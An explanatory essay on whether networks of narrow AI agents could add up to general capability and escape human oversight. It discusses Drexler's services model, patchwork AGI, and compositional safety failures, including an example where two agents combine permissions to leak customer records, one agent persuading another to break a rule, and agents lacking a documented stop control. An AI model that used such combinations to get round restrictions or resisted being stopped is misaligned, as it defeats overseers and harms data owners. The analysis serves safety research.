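# Networks of narrow AI systems: whether specialised devices could add up to general capability, and whether anyone could oversee them

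## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Networks of narrow AI systems are groups of single-purpose programs and devices that exchange data, requests or commands. A small example is a house where the thermostat, door lock and electricity meter all connect to one app. Airports, stock exchanges and hospitals run much larger ones. Each part can usually be tested separately by engineers and switched off by its owner, which is one reason such systems tend to cause less worry than the prospect of a single machine with human-like abilities.

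Two claims challenge that attitude. The capability claim is that if people deploy narrow systems gradually and connect them, the systems could together do almost anything a general system could do. The oversight claim is that a network could be beyond anyone's control even though each part of it is under control. Writers often make both claims together, which makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

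### The terms

A *narrow system* is an AI system or automated device that does one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is a chess program, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also uses in its glossary. The paper classes self-driving cars as narrow too. The term describes the range of tasks, not their difficulty or stakes. Driving is hard and mistakes kill people, but a self-driving car is still narrow because it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter.

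*General capability* is the ability to do most of the mental tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones. An ordinary office worker has it. Someone who usually reads contracts can plan a conference passably without having planned one before. Unfamiliar tasks matter for the capability claim because a thousand devices that covered a thousand listed tasks would still lack general capability if they couldn't do a new one.

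*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of systems, with general capability. People often picture it as a software colleague who works remotely and could take on any desk job. The Singapore glossary defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, but warns that definitions vary. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a stricter definition that requires AGI to do any task humans can routinely perform. The paper first describes AGI as a system and later as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. The definition here includes "a group of systems" to cover both descriptions. Without those words, the capability claim would be false by definition, and no experiment could test it.

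A *foundation model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is a large model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" and distinguishes models from the systems built around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

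An *AI agent* is a model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and plans again. A travel assistant that searches for flights, fills in the booking form, receives an error message and tries a different flight is an agent. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent under the definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government. The study adds that chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops, so a loop does not make a system general. In current usage, though, "AI agent" nearly always means an agent that runs on a language model.

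Systems that affect one another form a *network*, and each system is a *component*. The connection can be a direct call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that both read and write. A network can form without anyone designing the whole. Reid and colleagues mention office assistants that work for different employees and interact through a shared document or calendar.

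An *orchestrator* is a component that splits a task, sends the pieces to other components and combines what they return. A building contractor does the same with plumbers and electricians. Some commercial coding assistants already do this by assigning parts of a programming task to several worker agents. Outside coding, Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that firms had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Their finding comes from conversations with a selection of companies, including insurers, online marketplaces and startups, and could date quickly.

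A *protocol* is a shared standard by which components find and call one another. Email providers, for example, follow the same rules, so a message sent through one can reach a customer of another. The best-known protocols for agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which mainly connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to connect agents to each other. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP, while six, all of them business platforms, supported A2A. An agent can support a protocol without using it, but the gap suggests that connecting agents to tools had become more common than connecting them to other agents.

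### Two claims that can come apart

The capability claim is about *joint capabilities*, which are things a network can do that none of its components can do alone. Simple joint capabilities are easy to produce. For example, a camera and a motor can together open a garage door for a particular car. To support the capability claim, a network would have to show joint capabilities across most kinds of mental work, including on tasks that nobody had in mind when connecting the parts.

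The oversight claim is that people can control every component of a network and still be unable to oversee the whole. A component is controllable if someone responsible for it can test it, limit what it does and switch it off. Reid and colleagues describe oversight of a network as keeping enough sight of the agents' activity that the humans responsible can interpret it and intervene. Oversight may fail even when every component works as its maker intended, because the network acts too fast or does too much for people to follow, or because no one has authority over more than a small part of it.

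Taken strictly, the oversight claim assumes that each component is under control, but real components sometimes aren't. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents they studied, even though those four ran autonomously, but an undocumented way may exist. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. An accident in a network of such agents would be poor evidence that controllable components can form an uncontrollable network, though it would be a reason to build better agents.

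The oversight claim can be true of a network even when the capability claim is not. For example, a power grid can fail as a whole, though nobody supposes it is intelligent.

The reverse case, a system with general capability that is well supervised, is hypothetical but coherent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if one institution developed an AGI as a single agent, it could in principle measure what the system can do, check how well its behaviour matches what people want, fix problems and add safeguards before release. Plenty of people doubt that developers would manage this, but nothing in the definition of general capability rules it out. Tomašev and colleagues say the same of a team that deliberately assembles an AGI out of modules, since the team could build the safeguards in as it went.

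They also suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate visible transactions between agents instead of trying to align an opaque process inside one model. This is a hope about markets that someone would design for the purpose, not about any existing network. But it means a reader can take the capability claim seriously and remain unsure about the oversight claim, or even lean against it.

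The two claims are connected because a network that had general capability and that nobody could oversee could do far more damage than a blackout. That makes both questions important but doesn't help answer either.

### Four agents and a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate joint capability with four agents that together produce a financial analysis report.

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and sends the data gathering to Agent B.
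2. Agent B uses search to find market news and the company's filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from those filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, takes the figures and the market news and computes trends.
5. Agent A turns the results into a coherent summary.

The group can turn a one-line request into a finished analysis, a capability that no member has alone. On its own, B would end with a pile of documents and C with a table of numbers. D could identify trends but couldn't find the inputs it needs, and A would have nothing to summarise.

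This is an illustration, not an experiment, and the result depends on what the example assumes about the members. Agent A might be unable to write the report alone because it lacks the skill, in which case the division of labour matters. Or it might lack only the tools. If A runs on a capable foundation model, giving it a search engine and permission to run code could be enough for it to do the whole job. A would then no longer need the other agents, even though no component had become cleverer. "None of its components can do alone" could refer to the tools a component has or the tools it could have, and whether a network counts as having a joint capability can depend on which one an experimenter means.

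Producing the report is also only one kind of task, and the same four agents might be useless at planning a school timetable. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, since their own test for general intelligence in a network is that it routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, over a sufficient breadth of cognitive domains. The four agents solve one such task, which doesn't show that they could do so routinely or across many domains. The example also has no bearing on oversight, because one firm could own all four agents, log every hand-off and stop any of them at will.

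### Where the idea came from

The early popular version was about the internet. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?*, a blog post with device counts from 2014, is a typical example. It raises the possibility that a "strong AI", an old name for a machine with human-like general intelligence, might emerge from the apps, routing algorithms, GPS sensors, thermostats and traffic monitors that already exchange signals, and it acknowledges that the idea is not original. The post gives no mechanism beyond complexity and the presence of software that looks for patterns. It also shifts from one claim to the other, because the emergent mind is frightening mainly for the food supplies and flight schedules that run over the same internet.

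Later versions of the claim replaced spontaneous emergence with a division of labour. In 2019 the researcher K. Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many task-specific services are coordinated to achieve very high capability without needing a single all-purpose agent. By 2025 the claim concerned AI agents connected by protocols, and Tomašev and colleagues proposed the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that general capability may first appear in a group of agents that each lack it individually.

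### Narrow devices and general models in narrow roles

The kind of component has changed since the blog post. Its thermostat was narrow because of how it was made, but most of the "specialised" agents of 2026 are foundation models that have been given a role and still have their broad capabilities.

In Breeze, a product of the business-software company HubSpot, for example, a customer creates a workflow agent by filling in a prompt template, and the agent runs on an OpenAI model, according to Staufer and colleagues. Nearly all of the 30 agents in their index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The index doesn't show how common this is among specialised agents generally, because they deliberately left out products for a single field, such as legal analysis. Research prototypes look similar. *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA*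 (2026), a paper on answering questions about cartoons, cites a system called CAMEL in which two copies of one GPT-3.5 model play an assistant and a user. The paper also describes a design in which each agent uses a different model.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point precise by describing each agent as a triple $(b, p, \tau)$, where $b$ is the underlying model, $p$ the prompt that sets its role and $\tau$ its tools. A network is homogeneous if every agent has the same $b$, and Xu and colleagues say that most current multi-agent systems are homogeneous. They argue that one agent can imitate such a network by playing the roles in turn. At every step the single agent queries the same model with the same prompt and history as the network would, so its outputs have the same probabilities, and by induction so does the whole transcript. The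 proof assumes that tools behave deterministically, that hand-offs depend only on the visible history, and that the model's output has either no randomness or the same randomness in both cases.

Their tests covered coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A single agent roughly matched the homogeneous networks and cost less to run, since it did not have to process the shared context again for each role. So when a homogeneous network succeeds at a task, the success may be due to the one model that plays every role. This argument does not apply to a network of truly narrow devices, because its components differ in kind, and no prompt can make a chess engine work as a door lock.

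Some AI systems are narrower than a bare foundation model but much broader than a thermostat. A developer can train a general model further on, say, X-ray images. Tomašev and colleagues note that the software around a model can also tune an agent to one field at some cost to its performance elsewhere, making it a specialist in practice.

Evidence about role-playing agents therefore applies only indirectly to narrow devices, and some findings carry over better than others. If a team of language-model agents copes with an unfamiliar task, that is little evidence about a network of meters and locks, where no component has broad abilities. If one agent talks another into breaking a rule, that may not carry over either, because a meter does not act on arbitrary sentences. A failure caused by fast reactions and tight connections is more likely to carry over, since devices without language can also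 react to each other too quickly for a person to step in.

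## The argument that connected narrow systems could be general

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general intelligence could be a property of a large collection of AI services, most of which do one kind of job. He argued that AI could become as capable this way as it could through a single machine that pursued goals in the world and rewrote its own code to become more intelligent. Before 2019, people who worried about advanced AI usually pictured such a machine.

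### From services to general intelligence

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client. The client might be a person who wants a letter translated, or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the software that recognises pedestrians serves the software that plans the car's path. Describing AI as services specifies what a system does but not how it works inside. Software engineers already build large programs from components described in this way.

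The argument from there has four steps.

1. New AI services come from research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a network, preparing training data and testing the result. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything.
2. Drexler assumes that progress in AI will let people gradually automate all human tasks. AI research tasks are human tasks, so people will gradually automate those too. Programs could already search for better network designs when he wrote, although a person had to define which designs to search.
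3. Automated research and development is itself a service. Suppose an archive wants a system that can read eighteenth-century land registers. A development service would interpret the request, ask questions, propose a design, build and test it, and improve it after feedback.
4. A collection that includes this service can deal with an unfamiliar task by building something that does it. Drexler regards that open-ended ability to develop new capabilities as general intelligence.

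The third step separates Drexler's collection from a long list of devices, because the collection can develop a service that the list lacks.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. The two go together in humans but don't have to in software. The translation program on a customer's phone can stay the same for months while a development system elsewhere learns from millions of users and prepares the next version. So the collection can learn even if most of its components never do.

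In this account, agents are one product among others. A client could order an agent with a limited job, such as restocking a warehouse, or even the self-improving AGI agent of the older picture. Drexler thinks someone will probably build such an AGI agent unless others prevent it, but he claims it would add little, because the collection would already provide whatever the agent could do. He writes that the "C" for "comprehensive" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

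The argument depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. Someone who doubts that AI can automate the inventive parts of research has no reason to accept the conclusion, and Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". The argument also gives little support to the popular version of the capability claim, in which thermostats, cameras and traffic sensors together form a general system, because those devices can exchange signals without any of them designing a new device.

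### Matching tasks to services

A large collection needs some way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests representing both as vectors, which are lists of numbers that work like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Similar tasks get nearby positions. A common measure of closeness between a task $q$ and a service $k$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

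$$\text{similarity}(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\|q\|\,\|k\|}$$

A request to find pedestrians in night-time photographs would closely match a service trained on daytime street scenes. A developer or another program could then adapt that service to night-time images.

Drexler compares services to tiles on a floor. Each tile covers the tasks that one service can do, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. For those tasks, one fallback system would train or adapt a model on demand, and if that failed, a full research and development system would take over. These fallbacks would handle a wider range of tasks than ordinary services, but the first use of each new capability would take longer and cost more.

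Fast matching at this scale looks feasible. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 close neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and says the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. It is less clear that people can describe *tasks* so that a close match predicts success. "Recommend a raincoat" needs one match, but something has to split "settle this boundary dispute between neighbours" into several smaller tasks before matching can begin.

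### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent, but the components in their hypothesis are AI agents, and the network might become general without anyone intending it. They start by observing that current agents have uneven skills. An agent may reason at PhD level on one problem and make a basic mistake on an easier one. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software around them, so one may do well at a task that another does badly.

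Patchwork AGI would use those differences by delegating tasks. An agent would pass a task it does badly to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If no agent could do the task, the group could split it, restate it or work on it together. This could get around the limits of any single agent, such as how much text it can process at once. Tomašev and colleagues compare the result to a research institution that tackles problems too broad for any one scholar.

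Agents can delegate to each other only if they can find and understand each other, so protocols such as MCP and A2A matter to the hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards may do as much for general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. General capability would also depend on how easily firms can replace human work with agents. Networks will stay sparse if connecting an agent takes months of custom work, but the number of connections could grow very quickly if it becomes nearly effortless.

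The change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden. In the sudden case, many capable agents already exist but nothing distributes work among them well. Then someone introduces a better orchestrator, and the network can soon do far more, though none of the other agents has changed. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a network with no central orchestrator, in which agents look up each other's skills in a directory or buy them in a market.

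Nobody might notice at first, because a network spread across many companies has no release date before which anyone could test it. Besides the basic test of routinely solving tasks that no member can solve alone, Tomašev and colleagues propose three signs to monitor:

- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of capability
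- whether stable clusters with heavy traffic form in the record of which agents contact which

Traffic is the easiest sign to measure but probably the weakest evidence, since a payment processor is also at the centre of a stable, busy cluster. The other signs are more direct evidence for the hypothesis, but testers would need to know what each agent can do alone, including agents owned by competing firms. Tomašev and colleagues accept that there may be no clear moment when general capability arrives, and suggest watching trends as well as thresholds.

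They also describe a weaker version in which people are part of the network. Including people risks making the hypothesis trivial, because a network can do anything its human members can do. They answer that the network still counts as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and hire a person only for something narrow, such as inspecting a roof. That condition fits poorly with another passage in the same paper, which describes AGI as a mature economy of agents where people mainly do the orchestration and verification, so that much of the coordinating ability would be human.

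### One broad model or many specialists

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Many readers thought he expected a separate model for each task, which looked wasteful once foundation models became common.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that training a model from scratch costs \$10 million per task. Covering 1,000 tasks would then cost \$10 billion. A foundation model might cost \$2 billion to train and \$1 million to adapt to each task, for a total of \$3 billion. In general, if the foundation model costs $F$, adapting it costs $a$ per task and training from scratch costs $c$ per task, the foundation model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

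$$\frac{F}{c-a}$$

which is about 222 tasks in this example.

Automation would spread one task at a time with separate models, probably starting with the most profitable. A foundation model requires most of the spending before it automates its first task, but many more tasks can follow soon afterwards. That initial cost would also leave only a few firms able to supply the best models. This fits the AI Agent Index, in which nearly all the products depend on three model families.

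One reply is that Drexler defined services by what they do. A foundation model that translates in one window and writes code in another provides two services, and nothing in his definition requires two models. That is a fair reading of the report, but if one model can already do most of the tasks, the general capability existed before anyone connected any systems.

A better reply is that running costs favour specialised models. A firm trains a model once but pays for every use. If it sorts a million invoices a day, it has good reason to replace a large general model with a small one that only sorts invoices, and it can use the large model to help train the small one. So although building favours general models, an economy could have a few of them and many specialised models derived from them.

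Tomašev and colleagues rely on this second half of the economics. They argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, and that even if it became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. But a slight saving may not cover the cost of choosing, connecting and maintaining the specialist. Their argument also explains only why firms would use networks, not why those networks would gain any joint capability. For example, a firm might save money by sending invoices to a specialist that handles them no better than the large model would.

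### A mathematical case for specialists

A stronger claim is that specialists working together would outperform one general model. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to derive this mathematically in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Part of their case is what they call the "average trap". A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. If the best parameters for writing poetry differ from the best parameters for predicting protein shapes, a model that does both has to compromise. Liao and colleagues approximate the general model's total error as

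$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k L_k(\theta_k^*)+\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\left\|\theta^*_{\text{mono}}-\theta_k^*\right\|^2_{H_k}$$

The first sum is the error that ideal specialists would make, where $\alpha_k$ is how common task $k$ is and $\theta_k^*$ are the best parameters for it. The second sum is the error added by sharing one set of parameters, $\theta^*_{\text{mono}}$, across all tasks. It grows as the shared parameters move away from each specialist's best, and it grows faster for tasks that are more sensitive to such changes. $H_k$ measures this sensitivity.

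The other part of the argument is that specialists need less additional data to reduce their error. Liao and colleagues assume that each task varies in only a few dimensions, $d$, while the space of all possible inputs has many more, $D$. With $N$ training examples, the general model's error shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/D}$, and the specialists' error as $N^{-1/d}$, with an extra factor for the number of specialists. Halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data for a general model with $D = 10$, but four times as much for specialists with $d = 2$.

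Much of the specialists' advantage in this derivation comes from its assumptions. The specialists are given the division of the world into tasks in advance, while the general model has to learn as if inputs could fall anywhere in the larger space. A large network might learn the divisions on its own. The derivation also splits the data among the specialists, so nothing learned for one task helps with another. Such transfer between tasks is a main reason foundation models work well. The "average trap" may also disappear if a model is large enough to hold good solutions to many tasks.

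The main result also assumes near-perfect routing, meaning that almost every input reaches the right specialist. Liao and colleagues find that routing mistakes become more common as the number of specialists grows, and conclude that an intermediate number is best. In their formula, however, both the specialists' error and the routing error grow with the number of specialists, so a best number above one requires the further assumption that dividing the work more finely makes each specialist's task simpler.

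They accept that adding agents often makes real systems less reliable, and they blame badly designed connections. In their model, an early agent's mistake can grow as it passes along a chain, so a designer should add a check or a vote after long chains and before critical decisions. This advice is sensible, but blaming the connections is harder to test as a defence of the general claim, because anyone can attribute a team's failure to its layout.

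Another ICML paper, *Position: AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), argues more modestly that language models can serve as a store of patterns but lack a layer to select and combine them reliably. The proposed layer includes debate between agents, checks of the reasoning against the final output, and a lasting memory. The paper reports that this kind of control succeeded on causal judgement where fixed prompts failed. This result supports better coordination of broad models but provides little evidence about narrow ones.

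Other papers from 2026 express the same expectation but add little evidence for it. *Holos* (2026) describes a platform for very large numbers of agents and suggests that AGI may emerge from such an ecosystem. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) expects AGI to come from combining foundation models with private knowledge, the ability to act and feedback from real use. Both proposals rely mainly on language models, which are already broad.

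### Competition between tools and agents

Many of Drexler's services are tools that wait for a request, return a result and stop. A common objection is that competition will push firms towards agents instead. For example, one online shop might use a tool that recommends refund decisions for a clerk to approve, while another uses an agent that makes the decisions and sends the money. The second shop would be faster and wouldn't have to pay the clerk. Agents may also learn faster, since a system that chooses its own experiments can pick the most informative ones.

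Drexler partly agrees. He expects pressure to give AI systems tactical control in markets and on battlefields, where fast reactions are valuable. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. The refund agent fits his account because it has one limited job. An agent that ran the whole shop and set its own long-term plans would fit less well. If firms found such agents profitable, his view that there is little incentive to build them would be wrong.

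That would change what the collection is made of, but it wouldn't show that the collection lacked general capability. The objection matters even less to the patchwork hypothesis, whose components are already agents.

### How far single agents fall short

The patchwork hypothesis holds only if single agents fall well short of general capability, since otherwise a network could not get there first. Tomašev and colleagues argue that they do, partly on the grounds that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software engineering tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Their source, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

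The best models soon passed three hours. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation that developed the measure, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's tasks could measure reliably.

A long time horizon is not the same as general capability, however. The original tasks all came from software and research, and METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable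 Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work may also be harder for models than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. These data don't settle how general the models are, because they come from two firms and a firm's everyday work differs from a benchmark in many ways. But they make it harder to assume that a model that can complete 16-hour software tasks can also complete 16-hour tasks of other kinds.

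The three-hour figure is out of date, but the broader premise that models have patchy skills has held up better. Delegation can make up for patchy skills when agents have different gaps. If every available model is poor at judging which research questions are worth asking, delegating that judgment won't help. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, because copies should coordinate easily. But copies also tend to have the same gaps, and giving them different tools or prompts may not fill those gaps.

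The hypothesis also predicts that general capability will appear in a group of agents before it appears in a single agent. Each improvement in single agents makes groups more capable, but it also brings a single agent closer to doing the whole job alone.

### Where the generality lies

Splitting an unfamiliar task among specialists is demanding, because an orchestrator has to work out what the task requires, choose which specialist should do each piece, recognise a bad result and try something else. A component that could do all this for almost any task might itself be the general system, using the specialists as tools in the way an accountant uses a calculator.

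Drexler's report offers some support for this objection. A complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others and offers a single interface to them. Drexler says the result would model behaviour that people might have attributed to an aligned AGI agent, so a customer might be unable to tell the two apart.

He also replies that coordination is itself a speciality. In his example of a chemical-processing business, the knowledge needed to manage the whole overlaps only a little with that of the chemists, engineers and finance staff. That seems right about businesses, but the manager and all the staff are people with general capability. Tomašev and colleagues' comparison with research institutions and markets has the same problem. Human organisations show that general parts can achieve more together than alone, which doesn't establish that narrow parts can become general together.

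Brains are a better example for the capability claim, because a brain can plan a conference and no single neuron can. This suggests that general capability doesn't require a general component. But evolution and learning shaped the brain's connections over a very long time, while firms connect commercial agents, and each firm wants its own product to work.

Even the line between one system and many can be unclear. Drexler describes a translation model made up of thousands of small networks and a managing part that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The small networks specialised during training without anyone assigning their roles. Engineers would normally call this one model. Liao and colleagues think it follows the same design principle as a team of agents, although agents have separate parameters and can work through several steps.

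Experiments could help show where a particular network's generality comes from. One experiment would give the orchestrator the specialists' tools and test whether it could do the whole job alone, as Agent A might in the financial report. Another would replace the orchestrator with a simple lookup table. If the network still handles unfamiliar tasks, its generality must come from somewhere else. In Drexler's collection, the obvious test is to remove the service that develops new services and then set a task that no existing service covers.

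If most of the generality lies in one orchestrator, a developer can test that component and an operator can switch it off. There may be no such component if the generality depends on connections among thousands of agents with different owners.

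## The argument that controllable parts can make an uncontrollable network

The oversight claim starts from the general point that some properties pass from parts to the whole and others don't. A toy contains no lead if none of its parts do, but a person who can lift each part of a lorry may be unable to lift the lorry.

Every device in a network can be under someone's control without any one person controlling them all, just as every house on a street can have an owner without one person owning the street. Even someone with authority over every device might not know what to change if the trouble comes from what the devices do together.

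### A hundred thousand batteries

Suppose 100,000 homes each have a battery that can draw up to 5 kW, and every battery is set to charge when the price of electricity falls below the same threshold. One windy night the price drops below it, and they all start charging.

$$100{,}000 \times 5\text{ kW} = 500\text{ MW}$$

That is roughly the output of a mid-sized gas power station, and the grid has to supply it all at once instead of over an evening. Every battery is within its limits, so an inspector who tested any one of them would find nothing wrong. The new demand may then push the price back above X, so the batteries all stop, the price falls and they all start again. Reid and colleagues describe a similar cycle among shopping agents, which all switch to the cheapest energy seller, drive up its price and then all move to the next one.

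Each owner can unplug their own battery, but that removes only 0.001% of the demand. If a manufacturer could stop the whole fleet, doing so would suddenly remove 500 MW of demand, which would be a second shock to the grid.

Still, this network is badly designed rather than uncontrollable. The manufacturer could make each battery wait a random time of up to 30 minutes before charging, so that demand rose by about 17 MW a minute. Testing each battery isn't enough, because someone also has to consider the whole fleet and be able to change the charging rule. One manufacturer could do that fairly easily, but forty competitors that kept their rules secret would find it much harder. Their batteries would come closer to what the oversight claim describes.

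### Abilities that combine

The batteries cause trouble by doing the same thing at once, but components can also cause trouble by doing different things. An office might have two AI agents, one that can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another that can email anyone but can't open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but if they can exchange messages, the first can pass a record to the second, which can send it out.

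*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) turns this kind of case into a small theorem. Call the ability to read records $a$, the ability to send email $b$ and the forbidden result $c$. The rule is

$$a \wedge b \rightarrow c$$

which means that $c$ requires both $a$ and $b$. An agent with only one of them can't reach $c$, but a pair with both can. The paper also proves that this can't happen if every rule has a single condition. In that case, any result the pair can reach lies at the end of a chain that starts from one ability, so the agent with that ability could have reached it alone. A security team that maps abilities as dots joined by single arrows will therefore miss the problem.

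The paper concludes that better component design can't fix this. That seems too strong in the office example, where the company could rebuild the email agent to refuse any text marked as a customer record. But someone who tested the email agent alone would have little reason to add that rule.

Software engineers knew about this problem long before AI agents. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) links it to older research on "feature interaction", where features that work separately conflict when combined. The classic example is a telephone line with both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. When a second person calls, call waiting should play a tone to the owner, but call forwarding should send the caller elsewhere.

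### Why testing everything doesn't work

The obvious answer is to test the components together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Twenty components with 10 states each form

$$\binom{20}{2} = 190$$

pairs, which a team could check. They have $10^{20}$ joint states. A machine that tested a million of those every second would need about three million years. A twenty-first component would add only 20 pairs, but it would multiply the joint states by ten.

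Engineers can partly get around this. Each test puts all 20 components in some state, so it covers one combination for each of the 190 pairs. About 200 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of states for every pair. This often works because most software faults depend on only a few settings. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST reported that no failure they had studied needed more than six conditions to trigger it.

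But this method would miss the battery problem, which appears only when many thousands of batteries charge together. Any six draw at most 30 kW, too little to noticeably affect any grid.

Networks of AI agents are even harder to test. Reid and colleagues point out that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each trial many times. The agents also adapt to each other, and their owners may add or remove connections after the tests, so a tester may not be able to say what the system includes.

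### Accidents in complex systems

The best-known theory of such failures comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that operators didn't plan and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, the parts connect so directly and quickly that trouble in one reaches the others before anyone can step in.

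A university is complex but loosely coupled, since most problems there can wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning that they will happen eventually however careful people are.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed, because the light showed the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's position. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but together they led to a partial meltdown.

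Perrow also argued that such systems are hard to manage because they need two kinds of organisation that are difficult to combine. Their complexity means that people on the spot must be free to improvise, because head office can't foresee every problem, but their tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so they also need strict central procedures. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

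Perrow's critics, many of them at Berkeley, replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers handle hazardous, complicated work with very few disasters. His theory is also hard to test, because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so a long safe record doesn't count against it. The accidents he describes usually begin with parts that fail, so they are weak evidence for the strict oversight claim, which concerns parts that all work as intended.

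Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable parts can still produce an accident. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its software was designed to shut off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during descent. Investigators thought the software had probably treated that signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. In Leveson's account, the legs and the software had both done what their designers required.

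Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. A system needs constraints, such as "keep the engines on until the lander is down", and someone has to make sure each one holds. The battery fleet needed a constraint on how quickly its total demand could rise, and nobody had the job of enforcing it. Her work supports the premise that controlling each part isn't enough, but most of her book is about how engineers can control the whole, so it doesn't support the conclusion that nobody can.

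### When guarantees do combine

The strongest reply to the oversight claim comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, far more than the $10^{20}$ states in the earlier example. Nobody tests them all, but engineers can prove from the circuit's design that it works. A huge number of states therefore doesn't by itself make a system impossible to understand.

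For systems with several interacting components, computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning, much of it in the 1980s. Each component gets a kind of contract: if its surroundings behave in way $A$, the component guarantees $G$. For a component $M$, they write this as $\langle A\rangle\,M\,\langle G\rangle$. The simplest rule for combining two components is

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\,M_1\,\langle G\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\,M_2\,\langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\,M_1 \parallel M_2\,\langle G\rangle}$$

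The premises on the top line are that $M_1$ guarantees $G$ as long as $A$ holds, and that $M_2$ guarantees $A$ whatever happens. The conclusion on the bottom line is that $M_1$ and $M_2$ running together guarantee $G$.

The Mars lander's software was guaranteed to keep the engines on until touchdown, assuming the leg sensors signalled only at touchdown. If the engineers had written down that assumption and compared it with what the sensors were guaranteed to do, they would have found the mismatch. They could then have made the software ignore the sensors until the lander was almost on the ground.

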